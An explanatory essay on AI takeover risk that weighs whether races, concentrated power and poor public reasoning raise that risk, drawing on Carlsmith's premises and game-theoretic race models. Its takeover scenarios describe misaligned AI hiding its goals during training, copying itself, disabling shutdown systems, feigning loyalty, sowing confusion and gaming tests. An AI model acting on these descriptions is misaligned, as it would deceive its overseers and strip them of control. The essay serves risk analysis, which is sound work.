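# How AI races, concentrated power and poor collective reasoning affect the risk of AI takeover

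## The argument that only alignment matters

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which misaligned AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes and people can no longer remove them. Advanced AI may also bring other large problems. Developers may race each other, a small group may use AI to seize power, and persuasive machines may damage public reasoning. Some of those who worry most about takeover treat these other problems as side issues because they think none of them will matter if humanity loses control of its AI.

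An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, if a company rewards a coding system each time its software passes a set of tests, the system might learn to rewrite the tests. The company didn't want this, but at this scale an engineer can notice and fix it. Alignment is the work of making systems pursue the intended goals.

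Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it would also have to be that far ahead in fields such as physics, law, programming and military planning. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as AI that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

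Takeover becomes possible when a system is both misaligned and very capable. If an ordinary AI model misbehaves, its developer can recall and repair it, as a car maker does with a faulty car. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how that could stop working. A capable misaligned system behaves well throughout training, because good behaviour gets it deployed. By the time anyone discovers its real goals, it has made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

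### The argument in steps

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which they say is common among people who expect superintelligence. Either humanity fails to align AI and loses power permanently, or it succeeds and then uses AI to solve everything else. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes as examples. In section 5 of the paper they turn the view into an objection to their own position, which runs like this:

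1. Many of the other challenges will arise only after someone has built superintelligence.
2. If that superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it takes over, and the other challenges stop being relevant.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other challenges.
4. So alignment is the only challenge that anyone needs to prepare for now.

Step 2 can go by the name of the takeover premise, and step 3 by the name of the delegation premise.

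The argument is appealing partly because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely AI takeover is. According to the argument, early work on space law, for example, is useless if AI takes over and unnecessary if it doesn't, so skipping that work is at least as good in either case. Decision theorists call this dominance. But if early work would help in even one of the two cases, the likelihood of takeover matters again.

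The two cases also do not quite cover every possibility. A system could be misaligned but too weak to take over, or misaligned in a way that is not catastrophic. People would then still have to solve all their other problems, using a flawed tool.

The takeover premise describes what would happen if superintelligence were misaligned, without estimating how likely that is. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue for the claim in the title, which, according to the reviewer in *Book Review*, covers any superintelligence that people build with anything close to current techniques, under anything like present conditions. The reviewer would add "probably" before "dies". *Alignment is not all you need* sets out a more modest argument for similar priorities. On this argument, malfunctions will largely resolve themselves as systems become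 more competent, and existing interventions can deal with most misuse, which leaves misalignment as the hard problem.

### The other challenges

The list of things that the sceptic proposes to postpone is long. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while human institutions went on working at their usual speed. They use the name "grand challenges" for the developments whose handling would then significantly affect the value of present and future life. AI takeover comes first on their list, followed by these:

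- New destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and far larger nuclear arsenals, could make a global catastrophe easier to cause.
- Power could concentrate in very few hands, since a ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would no longer depend on human supporters who might desert.
- A regime could lock in its values by storing them in AI systems and copying them unchanged for as long as it liked.
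- Societies will have to settle what AI agents may do, who is liable for them and what rights they have, probably without knowing whether any of them are conscious.
- Whichever country or company first grabs resources in space could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting dominance.
- Competitive pressure could favour the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety, and push more careful ones to lower their standards.
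- AI-generated persuasion could spread false beliefs, or make people so stubborn that they ignore good advice as well.
- Enormous new wealth could fail to reach most people, or fail to appear at all under bad regulation.
- There will be challenges that nobody has thought of, much as people in 1925 could not have foreseen most of what the following century brought.

The term "non-takeover challenge" covers any of these, because none of them consists in AI taking over.

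### What the replies answer

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the objection. Searching by hand for drug candidates today, for example, will contribute little compared with what AI does once it speeds up drug discovery. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late. But they think waiting is a mistake for much of the rest of the list.

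Some challenges arise before AI is good enough to help with them. The clearest case is a human seizure of power. During very fast AI progress, a group could use AI of intermediate capability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. A later, more capable system could not simply be used to undo this, because the group would control it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, since a takeover is surely easier when the AI is assisting willing humans who already have considerable power. The same problem could arise for public reasoning if AI that disrupts it arrives before AI that can competently manage the disruption.

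Other challenges arise late but can only be dealt with early. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate. Replacing the people in charge also takes years, because politicians and chief executives typically serve that long, and whoever is in office when superintelligence arrives will decide what to do with it.

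One of these closing windows is the chance for the United States and China to agree, before either knows who will reach superintelligence first, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources gives a country the same expected share as a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, but a country that gains less from each further slice than from the one before will prefer the guarantee. Both sides therefore have a reason to sign now, but once one of them has won, it will no longer have any incentive to share.

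MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a solution superintelligence could provide won't help people who cannot or will not ask for it. Procurement rules may keep the best systems out of government offices. Officials may distrust the advice they get, or prefer systems that flatter them. Early work could remove some of these obstacles and widen access beyond the leaders of a few companies.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute disputes the delegation premise on different grounds. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, and that whether a rogue system escapes control is not the main issue. If he is right, an obedient superintelligence creates problems about as large as those it could solve.

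These are good replies to the claim that everything except alignment can wait for aligned superintelligence. They are much weaker against the takeover premise. A bargain between Washington and Beijing is useless if neither of them ends up in control, and norms on autonomous weapons will not restrain a system that has disabled the people who enforce them. The early seizure of power is a partial exception, because a dictatorship would harm people before superintelligence whatever came afterwards, but a takeover would remove the dictator too. Someone who thinks takeover very likely can grant nearly all of the examples and still regard them as preparations for a future that probably won't arrive. The replies do, however, defeat the dominance argument, because they show that early work helps if there is no takeover, and so its value depends on how likely that is.

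### Colbourn's objection and the wedding

Greg Colbourn pressed the point about likelihood a week after the paper came out, in an Effective Altruism Forum comment on the announcement by finm (Moorhouse) and MacAskill, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Takeover may be only the first item on the list, he wrote, but it "trumps all the others because it is the default outcome". He could quote the paper in support, since MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that there are reasonable arguments for expecting misalignment and takeover by default, without concerted efforts to prevent them, and that there is no widely agreed solution. Colbourn thinks the paper assumes that superintelligence can be aligned or controlled at all, which no one has established. He does not expect most of the other challenges to materialise, because they would arise only if humans controlled superintelligence.

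He was also unimpressed by the survey in the paper's footnotes. Just over half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of loss of control causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. He asked what happens in the other 90 per cent of cases if the figure is around 10 per cent. His own remedy was a well-enforced global moratorium on superintelligence, at least until people can build it safely or collectively decide to accept the remaining risk.

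Moorhouse replied five days later. He agreed that anyone who thinks takeover is overwhelmingly likely should focus strongly on preventing it. But he argued that the fact that failure at alignment would undermine almost everything else isn't enough to justify that focus, because it also matters how likely failure is and how much good the work does. In an example he himself called stupid, he pointed out that no couple spends nearly their whole wedding budget on car safety, even though a traffic accident on the way to the ceremony would undo all the preparations.

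He also disputed the word "default", which he took to mean what happens if nobody takes specific countermeasures, not what will probably happen. He allowed that the word still implies a real chance, perhaps 5 per cent or more. He wrote that it would be misleading to call death the default outcome of a road trip just because everyone would die if the driver never steered out of oncoming traffic. A critic who cannot describe how things turn out well has not shown that they will turn out badly, since describing the future accurately is hard for everyone.

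Colbourn objected to the wedding analogy because traffic accidents aren't very likely. He offered another version, in which one of the couple is joining a mission to Mars and half the engineers and scientists on the guest list believe, for detailed technical reasons, that the mission is a death trap. In that case, he argued, the couple should spend the whole budget on stopping the launch. He put the probability of takeover, given superintelligence, at about 90 per cent.

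Moorhouse is right that a risk that would ruin everything does not automatically deserve every resource, and he later explained that this was all he meant the analogy to show. But Colbourn is right that this offers little comfort if the risk is as high as Colbourn thinks. They mostly disagree about how high the risk is. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill called the risk of takeover high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and recommended pursuing many partial measures at once. Another commenter answered that such measures would probably not bring the risk below 50 per cent. Moorhouse thought that the gap between estimates might matter less for priorities than it seems, and compared someone who puts the risk at 60 per cent with someone who puts it at 1 per cent to show why.

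In both analogies, the wedding preparations have no effect on the safety of the journey, but real preparations can affect it. For example, a couple who leave late because nobody planned the morning may well drive too fast.

The sceptical argument has the same gap, because it assumes that alignment work can change the probability of takeover and work on the other challenges cannot. Suppose two worlds differ only in how well they handle some non-takeover challenge, and the probability of takeover is *p*<sub>good</sub> in the world that handles it well and *p*<sub>bad</sub> in the world that handles it badly. The difference *p*<sub>bad</sub> − *p*<sub>good</sub> is that challenge's feedback into takeover risk, and the argument works only if it is zero for every challenge on the list. If it is positive for even one of them, work on that challenge makes takeover less likely, so the conclusion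 fails even if the takeover premise is true.

MacAskill and Moorhouse nearly make this point, but they don't use it against the sceptic in section 5. Elsewhere, they write that shortcuts on safety could make catastrophic accidents more likely, and they name superintelligence as a technology where this might happen. They also think giving AI systems more freedoms could make a takeover easier or reduce their incentive to attempt one.

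Colbourn's remedy does not fit the assumption either, because it is a moratorium, not alignment research. A moratorium would require rival developers to agree to stop and governments able to hold them to it, so his plan for avoiding takeover depends on progress with competition and institutions. Progress on some of the other challenges may well have no effect on takeover risk. The law on asteroid mining, for example, seems unlikely to change anyone's decision to deploy a misaligned system, but it would be more surprising if a race between developers had no effect on that decision.

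## Separate problem, shared cause or cause of takeover

A race between developers and an AI takeover could happen in the same future without having anything to do with each other. They could also have a common origin, or the race could help to bring the takeover about. Slowing the race makes takeover less likely only in some of these cases. There are four relations to tell apart:

- A challenge is independent of takeover if handling it well or badly makes no difference to the probability of takeover, and nothing else drives both. The law on asteroid mining probably belongs here.
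- A challenge and takeover have a shared cause if some third thing makes both more likely. Very fast AI progress might put millions of people out of work and also leave developers too little time for safety tests. Mass unemployment and takeover would then tend to occur together, although neither produced the other.
- A challenge is a cause of takeover if handling it badly raises the probability of takeover while everything that doesn't result from it stays the same.
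- A challenge modifies another cause if it changes how much that other cause raises the probability of takeover.

Medicine may be an example of modification. Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market first, yet they don't seem to compete by releasing ever less safe drugs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) suggests that this may be because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards up. If he is right, weak AI regulators might cause little harm on their own but let competition cause much more.

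Modification also makes it hard to say how much of the risk each cause contributes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the probability of takeover is 20 per cent if there is a race and regulators are weak, and 5 per cent otherwise. When both conditions hold, ending the race would lower the probability by 15 percentage points, and so would strengthening the regulators. These contributions add up to 30 points, but doing both would lower the probability by only 15. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, includes a scenario of roughly this sort, a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single cause. The essay guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be like this.

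### Risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea of an existential risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, which cites the book, defines it as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor decreases that probability. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and AI takeover is only one way that could happen.

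Ord borrowed the approach from public health, where researchers count the deaths from each disease but also estimate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. His main example is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and thinks eliminating great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of it. That tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, which may be more than all natural risks combined. In a later update, Ord wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war.

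This example doesn't show that great-power war makes AI takeover more likely, because a war could raise total risk through nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens without changing the risk of takeover. Calling something a risk factor for takeover requires showing that it makes takeover itself more likely.

Something can also be both a disaster in its own right and a risk factor for another. A commenter on *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, on the same forum, points out that the label depends on what a person is working on. Someone in biosecurity treats great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism as one.

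The categories in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), are a poor guide to what each problem causes. The chapter lists races and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", which make every other risk more likely and more severe. It puts power concentration and the erosion of public knowledge under systemic risks, a separate category alongside misuse and misalignment. But it also says that the categories overlap, and that systemic pressures can worsen misalignment by encouraging rushed deployment. Concentrated power may therefore also affect the risk of takeover, even though the chapter does not list it as an amplifier.

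### Observing a condition and changing it

Even if concentrated control and takeover tend to occur in the same futures, spreading control more widely would not necessarily make takeover less likely.

Here is a case where the inference fails, again with invented numbers. AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Control becomes concentrated 80 per cent of the time when progress is fast, because nobody can catch up with the leader, and 20 per cent of the time when it is slow. Takeover happens 30 per cent of the time when progress is fast and 5 per cent of the time when it is slow, whether or not control is concentrated.

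Among these futures, a takeover occurs in 25 per cent of those with concentrated control and 10 per cent of the others. If courts broke up the leading company in every future without slowing AI down, the overall probability of takeover would stay at 17.5 per cent, because the danger comes from fast progress and concentrated control is only a sign of it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this. If *C* is concentrated control and *T* is takeover, *P*(*T* | *C*) is the probability of takeover in futures where we observe concentrated control. *P*(*T* | do(*C*)) is the probability of takeover if someone intervenes to concentrate control without changing anything that came before. The feedback into takeover risk, *p*<sub>bad</sub> − *p*<sub>good</sub>, is a difference between two "do" probabilities. In the example it is zero, although the observed difference is 15 points.

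A factor can even be correlated with AI takeover while making it less likely. For example, a government might take charge of AI companies only when it learns that one of them has built something dangerous. Government control would then be correlated with AI takeover even if it lowered the risk every time, just as being in hospital is correlated with dying.

An attempted AI takeover may also cause poor collective reasoning. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned system might gain power by spreading confusion, conflict and mistrust to weaken human institutions. If public debate collapsed shortly before a takeover, that might be an early part of the takeover.

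The effect of changing a condition also depends on how people change it. A government could reduce the concentration of power by making a company publish its most capable model, or by giving courts and legislators the means to oversee the company. Publishing the model would give many more people access to a possibly dangerous system, while oversight would not. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes a similar tension between controlling access to AI and distributing it widely, since a measure against one bad scenario may make another more likely. Any estimate of how reducing concentration affects takeover risk therefore has to specify how the reduction happens.

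Researchers have no record of past AI takeovers to search for correlations, so the best they can do is work out the steps that lead to takeover and look for evidence on whether a given challenge affects any of them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make and execute plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy. Such systems need not be superintelligent. He breaks the argument for expecting a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

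| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Where other challenges could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | A race could bring the date forward |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Rivalry adds a reason to build |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | A race leaves less time for alignment, and poor epistemics make a bad system look better |
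| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | All four affect who deploys what, and on what evidence |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Institutions and epistemics affect whether people notice and respond in time |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No obvious route |

A race probably doesn't have its largest effect on the incentive to build. Carlsmith puts this premise at 80 per cent mainly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, and they would be useful even without rivals. The figure can also rise by a factor of only 1.25 at most, compared with 2.5 for a premise at 40 per cent.

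A race can affect premise 3 more. It can change how much time and effort a developer puts into solving the technical problem before release, though not how hard the problem is. It also affects which systems seem attractive to deploy. Carlsmith includes in this premise the possibility that dysfunctional competition makes people willing to release a system they know may be misaligned.

He divides the decision to deploy into what the decision-makers believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are, whether the system is deceiving them, what experience they have had with earlier failures, and how well they reason in general. Collective epistemics affects the decision through these beliefs. The possible gains include profit, power and prestige, as well as keeping up with a competitor or stopping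 someone else from deploying first. A race affects the decision through the last two. Institutions can add to the losses through fines, liability and regulation.

Carlsmith illustrates the pressure to deploy AI with a story about chimpanzees. Scientists breed a species of chimpanzee much cleverer than humans and keep it in a laboratory, where the animals do intellectual work in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about people, and would seize power if that got them more food. But they can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. When a pandemic breaks out, people feel strong pressure to use them, and anyone who refuses falls behind competitors who accept their help. Many people might know the danger and still end up relying on the chimpanzees.

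The effect of concentrated power is less clear. Carlsmith argues that the more actors can build these systems, the more likely it is that at least one will be overconfident or reckless. By that argument, fewer decision-makers would mean less risk, though the risk also depends heavily on who they are and whether anyone can overrule them.

If misaligned systems start seeking power, people may still be able to correct the problem. Carlsmith expects early failures, which he calls warning shots, in weaker systems. But developers may respond by fixing the behaviour they can see without fixing its cause. Training a system not to lie, for example, may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will catch. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they are better at judging what they can get away with. And some actors may carry on even when the danger is widely known. He compares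 this to climate change, where emissions are still a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. But he also points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have held back from human cloning.

### What two changes do to the total

Carlsmith multiplies his six figures:

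0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

His original overall estimate was about 5 per cent, but by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Suppose that a harder race and weaker institutions raise premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 50 per cent each. The product becomes:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.080

The risk rises by more than half, from about 5.1 to about 8.0 per cent, because two changes that look modest on their own multiply. Each raises the probability of one premise by a factor of 1.25, so together they raise the total by a factor of 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56.

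The factor of 1.56 does not depend on the other four premises, so it holds even if they are out of date. Someone who is now certain that people can and will want to build these systems can set premises 1 and 2 to 100 per cent. The same factor then raises the risk from 9.9 to 15.4 per cent, an increase of 5.6 percentage points instead of 2.9. Preventing the same proportional rise therefore matters more when the dangerous systems are more likely.

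This arithmetic doesn't show that any race has such an effect, and Carlsmith doesn't estimate how many points a race adds to a premise. His 40 per cent figures already allow for some competition, because he was trying to forecast the actual world. Raising them to 50 describes a world that handles these problems worse than he expected. If the world handled them better, and each figure were 30 per cent, the original total would fall to about 2.9 per cent.

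Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also warns that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, because it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. This correlation matters here because one race could affect several premises at once. If misaligned systems are in use because work was rushed, the same rush will probably also hamper the attempt to correct them.

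### Three hard cases

Suppose a general uses an AI system that does exactly what he wants to make himself dictator of the world. Everyone else has lost control of the future, perhaps permanently, but this is not AI takeover, because the system is pursuing the goals its user intended. Carlsmith makes the same distinction, and his estimate excludes scenarios in which AI empowers human actors in the wrong ways. The dictator might even reduce the later risk of AI takeover, since he would have good reason to stop anyone else from building a system that could overthrow him.

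But the example assumes that the AI is perfectly aligned, and a real plotter could not be sure of that. He would be giving great power, secretly and probably in a hurry, to a system that very few people had examined. A misaligned system would have strong reason to seem loyal until he had seized power. So although a dictatorship run with aligned AI is a separate catastrophe from AI takeover, trying to set one up could cause a takeover.

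The second case is a race that leads to both war and rushed deployment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would bring three dangers at once: one country could overtake the other, a war could start, or humanity could lose control of AI. They think war becomes more likely because a race speeds up military automation and leaves less time for decisions in a crisis. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides may think they would win. And a country that fears a rival's breakthrough may be quick to attack. A race also makes it harder to keep control of AI because each side has a reason to cut safety work.

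These are arguments about mechanisms, and some are open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so they want the United States to avoid provoking China.

If they are right about the mechanisms, the race is a shared cause of war and takeover. An agreement to slow down could then reduce both risks, whereas a crisis hotline might prevent a war without making anyone test their AI more carefully. War could also cause takeover. Carlsmith names military conflict as a situation in which some actors may knowingly accept a real risk of their own death or permanent disempowerment, and a government losing a war might deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. The hotline would then reduce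 takeover risk too, but by less than the correlation between war and takeover suggests, because part of that correlation comes from the race.

The third case is the hardest to classify. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to seize it. Economies and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to reverse. Eventually, people may be unable to direct resources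 towards what they want, or even to meet their basic needs.

Gradual disempowerment still counts as takeover if the AI systems involved are misaligned. Carlsmith's argument covers many misaligned systems that gain power bit by bit, as long as humans end up permanently disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues call economies and states "misaligned" when they no longer give people what they want, but every AI system in such an economy could be doing what its owner asked. Gradual disempowerment would then be a non-takeover challenge, even though the outcome may be just as bad. If the systems have goals that their owners would reject, it is a slow takeover. Many real cases could fall in between, because it may be hard to say what the owner of a system running half a company would have rejected.

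For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Aligned superintelligent advisers might see the problem coming and warn people, as someone who accepts the delegation premise could argue, but a firm that acted alone on the warning would still lose business to firms that ignored it. The advice would help only if people could agree to act on it together.

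Even the version with obedient systems could make takeover more likely. Carlsmith points out that automated factories, power grids and weapons are easier for a misaligned system to control than ones that depend on human workers. A company that has dismissed everyone who understood its supply chain cannot easily switch off the system that replaced them. If a later version of that system is misaligned, it will already be running much of what it would otherwise have had to seize.

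## Why competing developers accept more risk: the models

A developer that lost control of its AI would suffer along with everyone else, so it isn't obvious why competition should make developers less careful. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when it would. The developers in these models know about the danger and want to avoid it, but each also has to consider what its rivals will do. In most of the models, researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

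Some of the papers deal with AI disasters in general. Their reasoning also applies to AI takeover, because a takeover would ruin every developer, no matter which one caused it.

### How a rival makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

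Building a working AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds one, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team without rivals would choose complete safety. Now suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can still win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. The rival's AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. The rival therefore holds back only if

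*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives its rival no reason to overtake it, which is Δ/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the rival could win with a level of almost 0.4. The rival would prefer that to losing, which would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

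In this example the rival never builds anything, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader cut its precautions. The closer the two teams are, the more the leader cuts. If they are exactly level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain, even if they mind losing only slightly.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when chance determines each team's capability, which can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know everyone's capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

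| Whose capabilities each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the risk rises because the top two teams are usually closer together in a field of five than in a field of two. When teams know nobody's capabilities, it rises because each team is less likely to win. Taking slightly fewer precautions improves a team's chance of winning, but it also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. A team would have won half the time against one equally matched rival but only a fifth of the time against four, so a team with many rivals has less to lose by being careless.

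Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capabilities. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. But at μ = 1, where cutting corners helps much more, the same change raises it from 56 to 72 per cent.

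Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether the risk is lower when teams know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, traces part of this result to the original model's extreme assumption that a team with even the tiniest advantage is certain to win. In the draft's model, the team that is behind sometimes wins. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities then compete harder if they are close and relax if they are far apart. The increase in competition outweighs the relaxation only when small leads very nearly decide the race. Otherwise, it is often safer for everyone to know everyone's capabilities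 than for each team to know only its own.

They also relax the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The more the losers' precautions matter, the higher the risk, because teams that are behind are less careful and every team is tempted to rely on other teams' precautions.

### The prize and the shared danger

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity between teams as given and assume each team chooses its precautions once. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a danger that builds up month by month, and separates the effect of wanting to win the prize from the effect of each company neglecting the danger it creates for others.

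In Gan's main example, three AI companies go through a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and making its AI more capable. If a company moves more slowly, safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but the company also runs dangerous systems for more months. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future of all three. Gan interprets the danger as misalignment.

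Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company with a one-year head start on two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

A company that arrives a month later loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because money is worth less later, and another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the prize, or 2.75 per cent in total. In return, the delay lowers the hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe, added up). If all three companies delayed by a month, the hazard would fall by an amount *V*. Each company produces a third of the danger, so a company that delays alone lowers the hazard by only *V*/3. It therefore delays only if *V* is at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. The delay also protects the other two companies, but the company that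 delays gains nothing from that.

Now suppose a common rule delays all three together. The hazard falls by the full *V*, and nobody's chance of the prize changes. The delay is worth it to the companies if *V* is only 0.25 per cent, so competition makes the requirement 33 times as strict. Gan gets these results:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
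|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% |
| Common rule that can delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Under the unlimited rule, companies would start by almost stopping capability research. They would still finish within six years, but only because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months. A rule with a one-year limit is easier to imagine, but it leaves the probability of catastrophe at nearly half.

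In the table, removing the prize for speed lowers the probability by 63 of the 69 points that separate the race from the unlimited rule. But Gan also tries the changes in the opposite order. If companies first have to count all the harm from their own speed while still competing for the prize, the probability falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then accounts for only about 39 per cent of the 69-point gap. Because the two causes overlap, much as the race and the weak regulators did in the earlier example, no single figure gives the prize's share of the risk.

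Racing can cancel some of the benefit of safety research, because companies respond to lower danger by developing capability faster. If every company has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, racing companies put the other 75 per cent into capability, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent under a common rule. If each month of safety research yields a quarter more knowledge, the probability would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the original speed, but the companies speed up and it falls only to 66 per cent. Even someone who cares only about alignment research therefore has a reason to care about the race.

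### Restraint by one company, and publishing everything

If only one company in Gan's example adopts the slow pace set by the common rule, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is only about 27 per cent as large as when the rule binds all three companies.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about commitments. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, a firm that can convincingly commit to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what a company keeps whether or not it wins. When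 companies are moving at nearly equal speeds, rivals respond to restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough and by speeding up if it is smaller. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly at the threshold between these two responses, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals. A company that slows down therefore can't count on others to do the same.

Both papers find that more competitors mean more danger. With two companies instead of three, Gan's probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent, and with four or five it is 81 per cent. These figures assume that adding a company affects the danger only by changing how fast everyone goes. If each new company also brings its own danger, companies may slow down in response, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies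 shifts resources from safety to speed. They also find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the number of companies. When there are few, the extra resources may let them do more safety work.

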